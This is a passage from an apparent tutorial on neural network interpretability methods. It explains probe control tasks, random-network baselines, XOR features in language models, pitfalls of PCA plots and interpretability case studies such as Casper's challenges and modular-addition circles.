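Their main concept was part of speech, with 45 possible tags such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, using roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so if they drew the adjective tag for "dog", it was labelled an adjective everywhere. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The highest possible score is therefore close to the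 share of test words that also occur in the training data.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. The nonlinear probes here have one hidden layer of their own:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
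|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe also learned nearly all the random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was a popular way to keep probes simple, but it made no useful difference here. Shrinking the nonlinear probe's hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags, so a probe with a flat boundary can still memorise.

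The probes also made different mistakes. The large nonlinear probe often wrongly tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in names such as "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them itself. If so, it computed a distinction that wasn't in the layer. They didn't test this explanation directly.

For a small network, the equivalent of a repeated word might be a sentence template. Suppose we made our 400 news sentences by inserting different names into 50 templates. We can give each template a random label and train the same probe on these labels. If the probe predicts them well, we should either use a simpler probe or put all the sentences from each template in the same set, training or test.

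### What random labels measure

Control tasks work only if the layer contains no information about the random labels, so that only the probe can learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) using GPT-2, a transformer language model with 117 million parameters. If a probe's score on the random labels depended only on the probe, replacing the model's weights with random ones should leave the score unchanged. Instead, the score fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a nonlinear one.

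The drop makes sense because the probe has to identify the word to predict its tag, so the control score depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the layer. Low selectivity can mean that the probe is too flexible, but it can also mean that the layer encodes each word's identity very clearly.

Li and colleagues found a case where testing on a randomised model reverses the conclusion drawn from selectivity. Instead of attaching a probe, they trained a short sequence of vectors to place before the input and had GPT-2 predict the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three they tested, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe, suggesting it was the most prone to learning the task by itself. But it learned the least of the three on the randomised model, where it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, about the same as always guessing the most common tag (12.6%).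 The linear probe got 38.8%.

Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to compare layers with the same type of probe, which only makes sense if selectivity depends on the layer. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer get more help from word identity. This is plausible, but the control task shows only that word identity is easier to read from that layer, not how much the probe for the real tags relied on it.

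A control score is best treated as an estimate of the accuracy a probe could reach by memorising. Selectivity doesn't measure the share of the accuracy that comes from the layer, because a probe that could memorise every word may still classify the real examples by a general rule.

### Controls aimed at a particular shortcut

We can make the random labels more informative by tying them to a specific shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, using activations recorded while two language models wrote out their reasoning. They inserted the activation vector at each token (a word-like unit of text) into a separate run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether the model then answered correctly. A linear probe predicted this label from the vector alone, with an average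 AUC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above chance just by working out a vector's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls for this:

- In the origin control, every position in the text has one fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position.
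- In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can still benefit from knowing the position, but nothing else about the vector helps.

For LLaMA, the probe's average AUC was 0.62 on the origin control and 0.55 on the within-position control. The within-position control is more useful here because it estimates how well a probe could do on the real task using position alone. The real probe scored well above this control on average and beat it in all 50 combinations of model and task. All vectors from the same question were kept on the same side of the split.

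The probe could still score well by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Shuffling labels within a position doesn't test for this, because it also mixes labels across questions. A control that does would shuffle the labels among the vectors of a single question.

### Information the layer inherited

Even a probe that has learned the right concept may be reading something that training didn't put there. We can look for this by training the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network of the same shape. The two comparisons answer different questions, and the XOR network shows why. The table gives the best accuracy any straight line can reach on its four inputs:

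| Concept | Raw inputs | Trained hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one input is 1 (XOR) | 75% | 100% |
| Both inputs are 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The first input is 1 | 100% | 75% |

Only XOR became easier to read in the hidden layer. A line could already pick out "both inputs are 1" on the raw inputs.

The gain for XOR doesn't show that training was necessary. If we draw the weights of two ReLU units from a normal distribution and set the biases to zero, XOR is linearly separable about 11% of the time. Separating it requires one unit with a positive weight on the first input and a negative weight on the second, and another unit with the signs reversed. With 64 random units, XOR is almost certain to be separable. The untrained network should therefore have the same number of units as the trained one, and we should try several random seeds. Random layers can also improve a linear probe's score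 on images of digits, as Alain and Bengio found with their untrained network.

The best evidence that training made a concept more accessible is a higher probe score on the trained layer than on both the raw input and the untrained network. If the score is higher only than the untrained network's, training improved on a random transformation, but it may simply have preserved information that random weights would have scrambled. If the score is higher only than the raw input's, the layer made the concept easier for a linear probe to read, but the architecture is enough to explain the gain.

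The choice of raw input matters for text. A linear probe on word counts can detect "mentions a country" very well by learning a positive weight for each country name, so a hidden-layer probe with 98% accuracy may be no improvement. If we keep some country names out of both probes' training data, the word-count probe has no useful weight for them. The hidden-layer probe can still succeed if the network represents countries similarly, which is a more interesting result.

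For language models, the results depend greatly on which weights we randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers that combine them across the sentence. A linear probe got 96.3% of the part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.6% on the trained second layer, so by this comparison training those layers hardly helped. But the control score on the untrained version was about 10 points higher, which suggests that its probe could rely more on recognising individual words.

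Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including its word vectors, and found much larger gaps. These are their results for a linear probe:

| Task | Trained GPT-2 | Random weights | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.6% | 38.8% | 12.6% |
| Type of named entity | 87.8% | 29.8% | 15.9% |
| Role of a phrase in the sentence's event | 77.4% | 48.0% | 33.4% |
| Type of grammatical phrase | 71.3% | 42.7% | 35.7% |
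| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 81.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% |

The random model scores higher than always guessing the most common label on four of the five tasks, because a word still has the same random vector every time it occurs. If we compared the trained model only with guessing, we would wrongly attribute this gain to training. On the last task, the trained model scores 81.2%, only 2.9 points higher than always giving the same answer, which scores 78.3%.

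A large probe training set can also hide the difference between trained and untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang discuss experiments by Zhang and Bowman, who found that probes predicted part of speech nearly as well from untrained recurrent networks as from trained ones. With fewer training examples for the probe, the trained networks were clearly ahead. It is therefore worth repeating the comparison with, for example, 1%, 10% and all of the probe's training data.

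### Testing under a different condition

None of these baselines removes a correlated concept, so we balanced football and other subjects in our news example. A stricter test is to train the probe only on football sentences and test it on sentences about other subjects, then do the reverse. This is called cross-condition generalisation, and Bernardi and colleagues used it in 2020 to study how groups of neurons in monkeys represent abstract variables.

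An ordinary random split lets the probe train on every combination that appears in the test set. The cross-condition test checks whether the direction that separates "country" from "no country" in football sentences also separates them in sentences about another subject. It does if "country" adds roughly the same vector in both conditions. If the network stores the concept differently for each subject, a probe trained on both may succeed while the cross-condition test fails. In that case, the layer has no common direction for the concept, although it may still contain the information.

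We should report AUC as well as accuracy here. If every non-football sentence scores 3 points higher than a comparable football sentence, the probe's old threshold might classify all the non-football sentences as "country". A high AUC on those sentences would show that the direction still transfers and only the threshold needs adjusting.

Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a test of this type by training a probe on one reasoning task and applying it to another. For both models, the probe scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. For LLaMA, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types, compared with 0.84 within a task. The probes' directions therefore partly overlap, but much of each direction is specific to its task. Probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types of task. Position alone gave about 0.55 within a task,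 so if its effect is similar across tasks, it could account for much of the transfer from arithmetic.

### The dispute over XOR probes

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that if a language model represents two features linearly, it will often represent their XOR linearly too, even if it has no obvious use for the XOR. Sam Marks disagreed and ran experiments to refute this, but it held in every case he tried (Marks, 2024, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*). This result makes both ordinary and cross-condition probe scores harder to interpret.

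One experiment trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, using statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", half with the prefix "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". The probes classified almost perfectly whether a statement either started with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both (the XOR of the two features). Probes could also detect the XOR of two arbitrary words added to randomly generated text. With about 2,400 training statements and 5,120 units, a linear probe could have separated the training data under any labels, but chance can't explain near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements.

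This affects cross-condition tests. Let $a$ be 1 if a sentence mentions a country and −1 if it doesn't, and let $b$ be 1 for football and −1 for other subjects. Suppose the layer stores $a$, $b$ and their XOR along three perpendicular axes, with the XOR at strength $s$:

$$h=(a,\; b,\; -s\,ab)$$

If we train only on sentences with $b=-1$, the third coordinate is $sa$, so it predicts the concept as well as the first one does. The difference between the class means points along $(1, 0, s)$, and the probe's score is $(1+s^2)a$. For football sentences, the third coordinate changes sign and the score becomes $(1-s^2)a$. With $s=0.5$, the probe still works, but the gap between the two classes' scores shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5. With $s=1$, both classes score 0, and with a larger $s$ the probe misclassifies every football sentence.

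The football feature never varied in training, so it was not correlated with the concept, but it still spoiled the probe. Training on equal numbers of examples from both subjects fixes this case because the XOR coordinate then averages out. Nobody can vary every feature a language model might represent, though. Thirty features have 435 pairwise XORs, and about a billion XORs if we include larger combinations.

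In practice, probes often transfer. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements, although transfer from ordinary to negated statements was worse. Probes probably transfer because $s$ is usually small. In his PCA plots, "contains not" and "starts with Alice" appeared along the first and third components, while their XOR became visible only after the fifth. Marks was unsure why the original features were so much stronger than their XOR.

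Commenters on the post offered several explanations for why the XORs are there at all. One is interference. Suppose the model adds $v_a$ for one feature and $v_b$ for another, but the computations share some parts and so disturb each other when both features are present. With $a$ and $b$ now equal to 0 or 1, the activation vector is

$$h = a\,v_a + b\,v_b + ab\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the disturbance. Since XOR equals $a+b-2ab$, a probe can compute it by choosing $w$ so that $w\cdot v_a=1$, $w\cdot v_b=1$ and $w\cdot\delta=-2$. Such a $w$ exists whenever the three vectors are linearly independent, however small $\delta$ is. The model doesn't need to compute XOR on purpose, and the weak signal matches the PCA plots.

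Other commenters thought that some XORs could be useful. For example, combining a statement's content with whether it contains "not" helps determine whether the statement is true. A model might also compute many combinations early so that later layers can use whichever ones turn out to be relevant. That is harder to believe for a combination like "contains true XOR contains banana". Both explanations could be partly right.

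Marks used an untrained baseline to test whether any network with this architecture would produce the XORs by accident. He shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and found that a linear probe no longer scored above 75% on "Alice XOR not". A probe gets 75% by detecting whether either feature is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. So the XOR seems to depend on what the model learned, even if it is only a by-product.

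This baseline was flawed too. Some accuracies on the shuffled model were well below 50%, and Marks and a commenter traced this to the way he had split a small, balanced dataset. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true, and the training set happens to contain all five true ones and three false ones. The two left for testing are both false, so a probe that learned to associate India with truth gets them wrong. Marks then repeated the experiments on 10,000 generated texts.

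The finding may not hold for every pair of features either. One commenter probed another model for the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews. Those probes scored at most 75%, while probes for the separate features scored above 90%. The commenter described this as a low-confidence result.

As a simple precaution in our own experiments, we can probe for the XOR of the concept and some irrelevant property, such as whether the sentence has an even number of words. We learn little from this test unless a linear probe for the irrelevant property also works. If it does, and the XOR probe scores as well as the concept probe, then even a property the network has no obvious use for can be linearly readable in this layer, so a high score for the concept is weak evidence that the concept is important to the network.

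### What each check rules out

All of these checks concern what a probe can read from the layer, so they leave open whether the network uses it.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score compared with shuffled labels | Separation by luck | Memorised items that occur in both training and test data |
| Control task with a random label per item | Memorisation as a full explanation, if the control score is low | Whether a high control score is due to the probe or the layer |
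| Shuffling labels within one position or group | A score based only on that position or group | Other shortcuts, such as how difficult a question is |
| Probe on the raw input | A concept that was already as easy to read before the layer | Whether a random layer would give the same gain |
| Probe on untrained networks of the same shape | A score that the architecture produces without training | Whether training made the concept readable or just preserved it |
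| Training under one condition and testing under another | A rule that works only in the training condition | Correlated concepts that behave the same way in both conditions |
| Probe for the XOR with an irrelevant property | If it fails, the worry that any combination is equally readable | Why the layer makes the concept readable |

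## Reading PCA plots of a layer

Unlike a probe, PCA needs no labels, so it can reveal a pattern that nobody thought to test for. A PCA plot shows a layer's activation vectors along the two directions in which they vary most, though the layer may have hundreds of dimensions. We have to work out what any pattern means, and the network may rely on directions that hardly show up in the plot.

### Computing the components

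We can do the whole calculation by hand for the XOR network's hidden layer, whose activation vectors for the four inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1).

1. Centre the points by subtracting each unit's mean. The means are 1 and 0.25, so the centred points are (−1, −0.25), (0, −0.25), (0, −0.25) and (1, 0.75).
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, here 0.5 and 0.1875. The other entry, 0.25, is the covariance, which is positive because the two units tend to rise together.
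3. Find the eigenvectors of $C$, which are the directions $v$ with $Cv=\lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is the variance of the points along $v$. Here the eigenvectors are (0.87, 0.48), with variance 0.639, and (−0.48, 0.87), with variance 0.049. They are at right angles to each other.
4. Divide each variance by the total. The first component explains 93% of the variance and the second explains 7%.

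A point's score on a component is the dot product of the centred point with that component's direction. These are the coordinates in a PCA plot:

| Input | XOR | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.24 | 0.17 |

The first component orders the inputs by how many ones they contain. No single threshold on it separates the XOR classes, because the positive cases are in the middle. A threshold at zero on the second component does, so the output of this network depends on a direction with only 7% of the variance.

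A PCA plot is a linear projection of the layer's activations, so it can hide a linear separation but can't create one. Points of two colours can overlap completely in the plot and still be linearly separable along a later component.

The sign of a component is arbitrary, so two runs can produce mirror images of the same plot. If two components have nearly equal variance, a slightly different sample can rotate both axes within the plane they span, so we should interpret the plane and not the individual axes.

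### A routine for reading the plot

We start by plotting the first two components without colours, and note the shape of the plot and the share of variance these components explain. Then we colour the points by the network's output, by each candidate concept and by properties we consider irrelevant, such as sentence length. If sentence length explains a cluster as well as "mentions a country" does, the plot gives us no reason to prefer the concept.

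Next, we look at the inputs at the ends and corners of the shape, since these often suggest concepts that weren't on our list. We can also check which units have large weights in each component and what those units respond to. Finally, we repeat these steps for the third and later components, because a concept may be visible only there.

With ten candidate concepts and ten pairs of components, we would look at 100 plots, and some would probably show a pattern by chance. Any pattern we find this way is a hypothesis to test on new examples, with a probe or an intervention.

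### The MNIST challenge

In 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT challenged people to work out a secret labeling rule by studying a network trained on it. The rule gave about half of the MNIST digit images the label 1 and the rest the label 0. Casper trained a small convolutional network on these labels, and it labeled 95.58% of the test images correctly. As a hint, he provided one of the images, a handwritten "1".

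Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes how Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved one of the challenges. They applied PCA to the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 units. The first two components explained about 90% of the variance, and the points plotted on them formed a V. When they coloured the points by label, the images with label 0 were all near the corner of the V, and those with label 1 were along its two arms.

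To find out what the arms represented, they generated an image for each unit that activated it as strongly as possible. Most of the informative images looked like either a "1" or a photographic negative of one. The "1" units had positive weights in both components, so they pushed points up the right arm. The negative-"1" units pushed points up the left arm.

The hint image was the most extreme point on the right arm. The most extreme training image on the left arm was a "0", which did not explain what that arm measured. No image in the dataset could have explained it, because MNIST contains no negatives of digits. A negative of the hint image, when run through the network, landed in exactly the direction of the left arm.

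The recovered rule scores each image $x$ by its dot product with $c-0.5$, where $c$ is the hint image. Images with a score between −17,305 and −7,762 get the label 0, and all others get the label 1. These labels match the network's for 96.2% of images. A better match to the true rule might not have raised this figure, because the network mislabels more than 4% of images.

Casper's actual rule used the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. An image got the label 1 if its distance from the hint image was small or large and 0 if it was in between. This sounds different from the recovered rule, but the two are almost the same. If every pixel of $c$ is either 0 or 1 and the pixels of $x$ lie between 0 and 1, then

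$$\sum_j|x_j-c_j|=\sum_j c_j-2\,x\cdot(c-0.5)$$

The distance is a constant minus twice the dot product, so a medium distance means a medium score. This formula is a good approximation because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. The formula also explains the left arm, since being far from an image means being close to its negative.

Casper later regretted giving the hint, because it let one person find the rule without analysing the network's internals. He was still confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. Looking at extreme points would have revealed the meaning of the right arm without a hint, but finding the meaning of the left arm required a guess.

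### Why the plot was a V

Let $s$ be an image's similarity score, shifted so that the middle of the label-0 range is at zero, and scaled so that images with $|s|>1$ get the label 1. As with XOR, one class lies between two groups of the other, so no single threshold on $s$ works. Now take two ReLU units:

$$u=\max(0,\,s-1),\qquad v=\max(0,\,-s-1)$$

Images in the middle have $u=v=0$. Images similar to the "1" lie along the $u$ axis, and images similar to its negative lie along the $v$ axis. The three groups form a right angle, which looks like a V when rotated. A line such as $u+v=0.1$ cuts off the corner, separating the labels except for images very close to the thresholds. Without the ReLU, $u+v$ would equal −2 for every image, so the points would lie on one straight line, as they would in the XOR network.

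The arithmetic also explains why the label appears on the second component. Suppose equal numbers of images have $s=-3$, $s=0$ and $s=3$, which puts them at (0, 2), (0, 0) and (2, 0). The difference $u-v$ takes the values −2, 0 and 2, with a variance of 8/3. The sum $u+v$ takes the values 2, 0 and 2, with a variance of 8/9. The first component therefore follows $u-v$, which distinguishes the two arms, and accounts for 75% of the variance. The second follows $u+v$, which determines the label, and accounts for the other 25%.

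### Testing the reading

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn sorted the 200 units into 48 detectors for the "1", 31 detectors for its negative and 121 units that appeared to do nothing. They first tried setting a group of detectors to zero. When they did this to the negative-"1" detectors, the network labelled almost every image 1. Zero was not a neutral value for these units, because their contribution to the output is below zero when they detect nothing.

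They then ablated units by replacing each one's activation with its minimum over the dataset. For images similar to the "1", ablating the "1" detectors reduced agreement with the network's original labels to 50% (chance), while ablating the other group had almost no effect. For images similar to the negative, the results were reversed. Ablating both groups always destroyed performance.

Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the swap shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. They gave each of the 121 idle units its activation from a random image. Detectors that should be inactive got their activations from other images for which they should also be inactive, and detectors that should be active got theirs from images with similar scores. With all these swaps made at once, the network kept 93% to 94% of its labels, as long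 as the scores of the swapped images differed by no more than about 1%. The hypothesis therefore explains most of the network's behaviour, but 6% to 7% of the labels depend on something else.

### The transformer challenge

Casper's second challenge used a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, each from 0 to 112, and outputs a label. He trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. The secret labeling rule summed several terms, including one that depends on whether $x^2<200\sqrt{y}$ and another that depends on the remainder when the whole part of $x^{1.5}$ is divided by 8.

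Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied PCA to the vector that the attention mechanism passes to the transformer's ReLU layer. They plotted the first two components and coloured each point by the network's label. The classes were already separated, but the boundary was bent. The network labelled a pair 1 only if it lay beyond a threshold along two different directions. This rule reproduced 97.4% of the network's labels. A PCA plot of the activations after the ReLU layer showed a straight boundary.

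The plot showed where the network had solved the task but not how. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fixed the attention at its average values, each pair's position along either direction was a number looked up for $x$ plus a number looked up for $y$. Four lists of such numbers reproduced 91.5% of the full network's labels. The lists contained no formula, and the researchers argued that the network had memorised its training pairs and filled in the gaps between them. If so, the network never contained the secret rule. Casper accepted this as a solution, but with a qualification, because nobody had recovered the rule.

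A later analysis of the same transformer, *thoughts about the mechanistic interpretability challenge 2*, gives a different account. It selected four of the 1,024 units in the ReLU layer and found that they alone matched 98.7% of the network's labels. It proposes that the network assigns each value of $x$ a pattern, such as "label 0 for small $y$, then label 1", and learns roughly where the label switches. Its author built a transformer by hand that works this way, which shows only that a transformer can use this method. The post acknowledges that the account lacks independent validation.

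The two analyses also differ on attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that fixing all eight attention heads at their averages preserved 92.9% of the labels, and they expected to find little of interest there. The later post found that leaving two heads free raised this to 98.9%. A linear classifier trained on the vector before the ReLU layer recovered $x$ with 100% accuracy but $y$ with only 78%. Colouring the PCA plot by label would not have shown this difference, which could explain why the network makes mistakes near the points where the label switches.

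### One circle, two algorithms

Even a clear, familiar shape can be compatible with more than one computation. The best-known example comes from networks trained on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers turn this addition into rotation about a circle, and confirmed it with ablations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as highly consistent across many studies.

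In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two types of transformer with $p=59$. One had ordinary attention and the other had constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. In both, PCA of the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers) usually showed a circle. The number $a$ was at the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$.

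The obvious way to use the circle is to add the angles, as a clock does when three hours pass after ten o'clock. This requires multiplication, since $\cos(wa+wb)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$, and ordinary attention can multiply. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. Their Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two vectors:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

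All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3, of 0 and 4, and of 6 and 10 all lie on the line through 2 and 8, and all three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12. The network only needs to identify the line to find the sum, and it can do this with absolute values built from ReLUs. The method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the circle, although the sums differ. The network therefore combines several circles with different values of $k$.

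The score for the correct answer doesn't depend on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are in the Clock algorithm, but in the Pizza algorithm it falls as they approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with "distance irrelevance", which is low when the distance explains most of the variation in that score. They also compared the gradients, which measure how a small change to each input vector affects the output. The Pizza algorithm treats the two vectors symmetrically, so its gradients should match.

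| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| PCA plot of the embeddings | Circle | Circle |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Cosine similarity of the two gradients | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Zhong and colleagues' classification | Pizza | Clock |

The embeddings of the constant-attention network also contained three extra circles that contributed little. Using only these, the network got 16.7% of answers right, compared with 99.7% for the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and then became mostly redundant.

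Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released and applied PCA one step later, to the weighted sums that enter the ReLU layer, using only units that respond to the same $k$. If the Clock network had already added the angles, these points should form a circle. Both networks instead produced the same filled disc, which is the shape midpoints would form. Two components explained over 99% of the variance.

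This is good evidence that the ordinary-attention network doesn't complete the Clock calculation before its ReLU layer. It is weaker evidence that both networks use the same algorithm, because their embedding plots had already matched even though their outputs differed. If they do use the same algorithm, we still need to explain why the gradients and the correct answers' scores differ so much between them.

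Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Four components each explained about 25% of the variance, and together they formed a torus, the surface of a ring. A plot of any two of these components shows only about half of the variance.

Choosing the wrong pair of components can also make a circle look like something else. Each value of $k$ contributes two components, a cosine wave and a sine wave, and plotting these against each other gives a circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that pairing components with different values of $k$ gives looping patterns called Lissajous curves. It proposes that this explains the "non-circular" embeddings that Zhong and colleagues had found but not accounted for. The explanation may not cover all of them, because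 only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks passed a test of whether each component was a pure wave, and that test doesn't depend on the pairing.

### Variance and importance

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, but a direction with little variance can still strongly affect the next layer if its weight there is large. Suppose one axis of a layer holds irrelevant variation with a variance of 25, and a perpendicular axis holds a concept, at +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent. With equal numbers of each, the concept's variance is 1. The first component then holds 25/26 (96%) of the variance but no information about the concept, while a probe on the second component classifies every example correctly.

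Standardising the units would equalise the variances here, but only because each axis is a single unit. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both units have a variance of 13. Standardising then scales them equally, so the first component still misses the concept.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained network with this problem. The network had to report two features of a binary input vector, one easy (a linear function of the inputs) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It reported both with perfect accuracy on held-out examples. In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one, although the output layer read both in the same way. Even the units that carried information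 about the hard feature usually responded more strongly to the easy one.

The gap in variance between the simple and hard features came partly from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first account for more of the variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't disappear. Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. XOR, for instance, allows different intermediate boundaries, and a network that uses several of them spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions.

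Later interventions don't necessarily correct this bias. If we use PCA to choose which directions to edit, we may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, warns that autoencoders trained to find a layer's features can have the same weakness. These networks learn to compress and rebuild the layer's activations, and their training penalises squared errors, which favours features with high variance.

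For the last hidden layer, we can avoid the problem by using the output weights. A network with two output labels has a weight vector for each, and the difference between them is the only direction in the layer that affects which label the network predicts. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn drew this direction on their plot of the MNIST network and found it pointed towards the corner of the V. For other concepts and earlier layers, we can use labels to choose the projection instead, as a later example does.

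### Curves that PCA creates

Some shapes in a PCA plot come from PCA itself. Suppose a network reads a long text, and its activation vector takes a small step in a random direction at every word. Although this path has no cycles and no preferred direction, if the layer has enough units, the score on the $k$-th component closely follows the wave $\cos(\pi kt)$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the first word to 1 at the last. The first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

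The waves appear because words close together in the text have similar activation vectors, so the components with the most variance change slowly along the text. The first two roughly follow $\cos \pi t$ and $\cos 2\pi t$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. Since $\cos 2\pi t=2\cos^2\pi t-1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, which we could easily mistake for a sign that the network treats the beginning and end of the text alike. Maxwell Shinn called such waves phantom oscillations in 2023, and they can arise in any data that change smoothly over time or space.

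One control for this artefact is to run PCA on artificial data that are as smooth as the real data but otherwise random. If the same curve appears, its shape alone is not evidence about the network. This is a better control than repeating the analysis on a different half of the units, which doesn't expose the artefact because each half follows its own random path and produces the same waves.

An intervention gives stronger evidence than a plot. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of their constant-attention network, it still got 32.8% of the answers right, and it failed at the distances between $a$ and $b$ that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The V in the MNIST network would not have been convincing by itself either, but the labels matched its corner and arms, and ablating each group of detectors affected only the images on that group's arm.

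### More concepts than units

PCA returns at most as many components as the layer has units, and they are all perpendicular. A layer can store more concepts than that if their directions are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training small networks to compress many features into a few units and then reconstruct them.

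Five concepts can share two units if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The activation vector's position along the first concept's direction is 1 when only that concept is present and 0.31 or −0.81 when only one of the others is present, so a threshold of 0.65 detects the first concept without error in these cases.

If each concept is present equally often and always alone, the variance is the same in every direction. The two principal components each explain 50% of it, their directions are arbitrary, and neither corresponds to a concept. The plot is still useful because it shows five separate clusters.

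The code stops working when concepts often occur together. If the first concept's two neighbours are present without it, their contributions along its direction total 0.62. If the first concept occurs with one of the two more distant concepts, the total is only 0.19. No line can then separate every case with the first concept from every case without it. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that are rarely present, which also tend to contribute little variance. In a layer with hundreds of units, such concepts may not form visible clusters in any plot of two components, even when a linear probe can detect them.

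## Testing whether the network uses what was found

We need interventions to test whether the rest of the network uses a concept that a probe or a plot has found.

### Readable but unused

We gave the XOR network an unused hidden unit by hand, but training also produces networks that encode concepts they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They started with a dataset of 392,702 training pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense is the same in all these pairs, so it can't help with the task. They trained networks on these pairs and, for comparison, on an equally large sample of the full dataset. They then froze the networks and trained a nonlinear probe to predict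 tense from their sentence vectors.

For one recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sentences used different verbs, so it couldn't have reached this accuracy by memorising verbs.

Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still close to each other and above chance. The automatic rule for sorting sentences by tense agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense data, which weakens the design.

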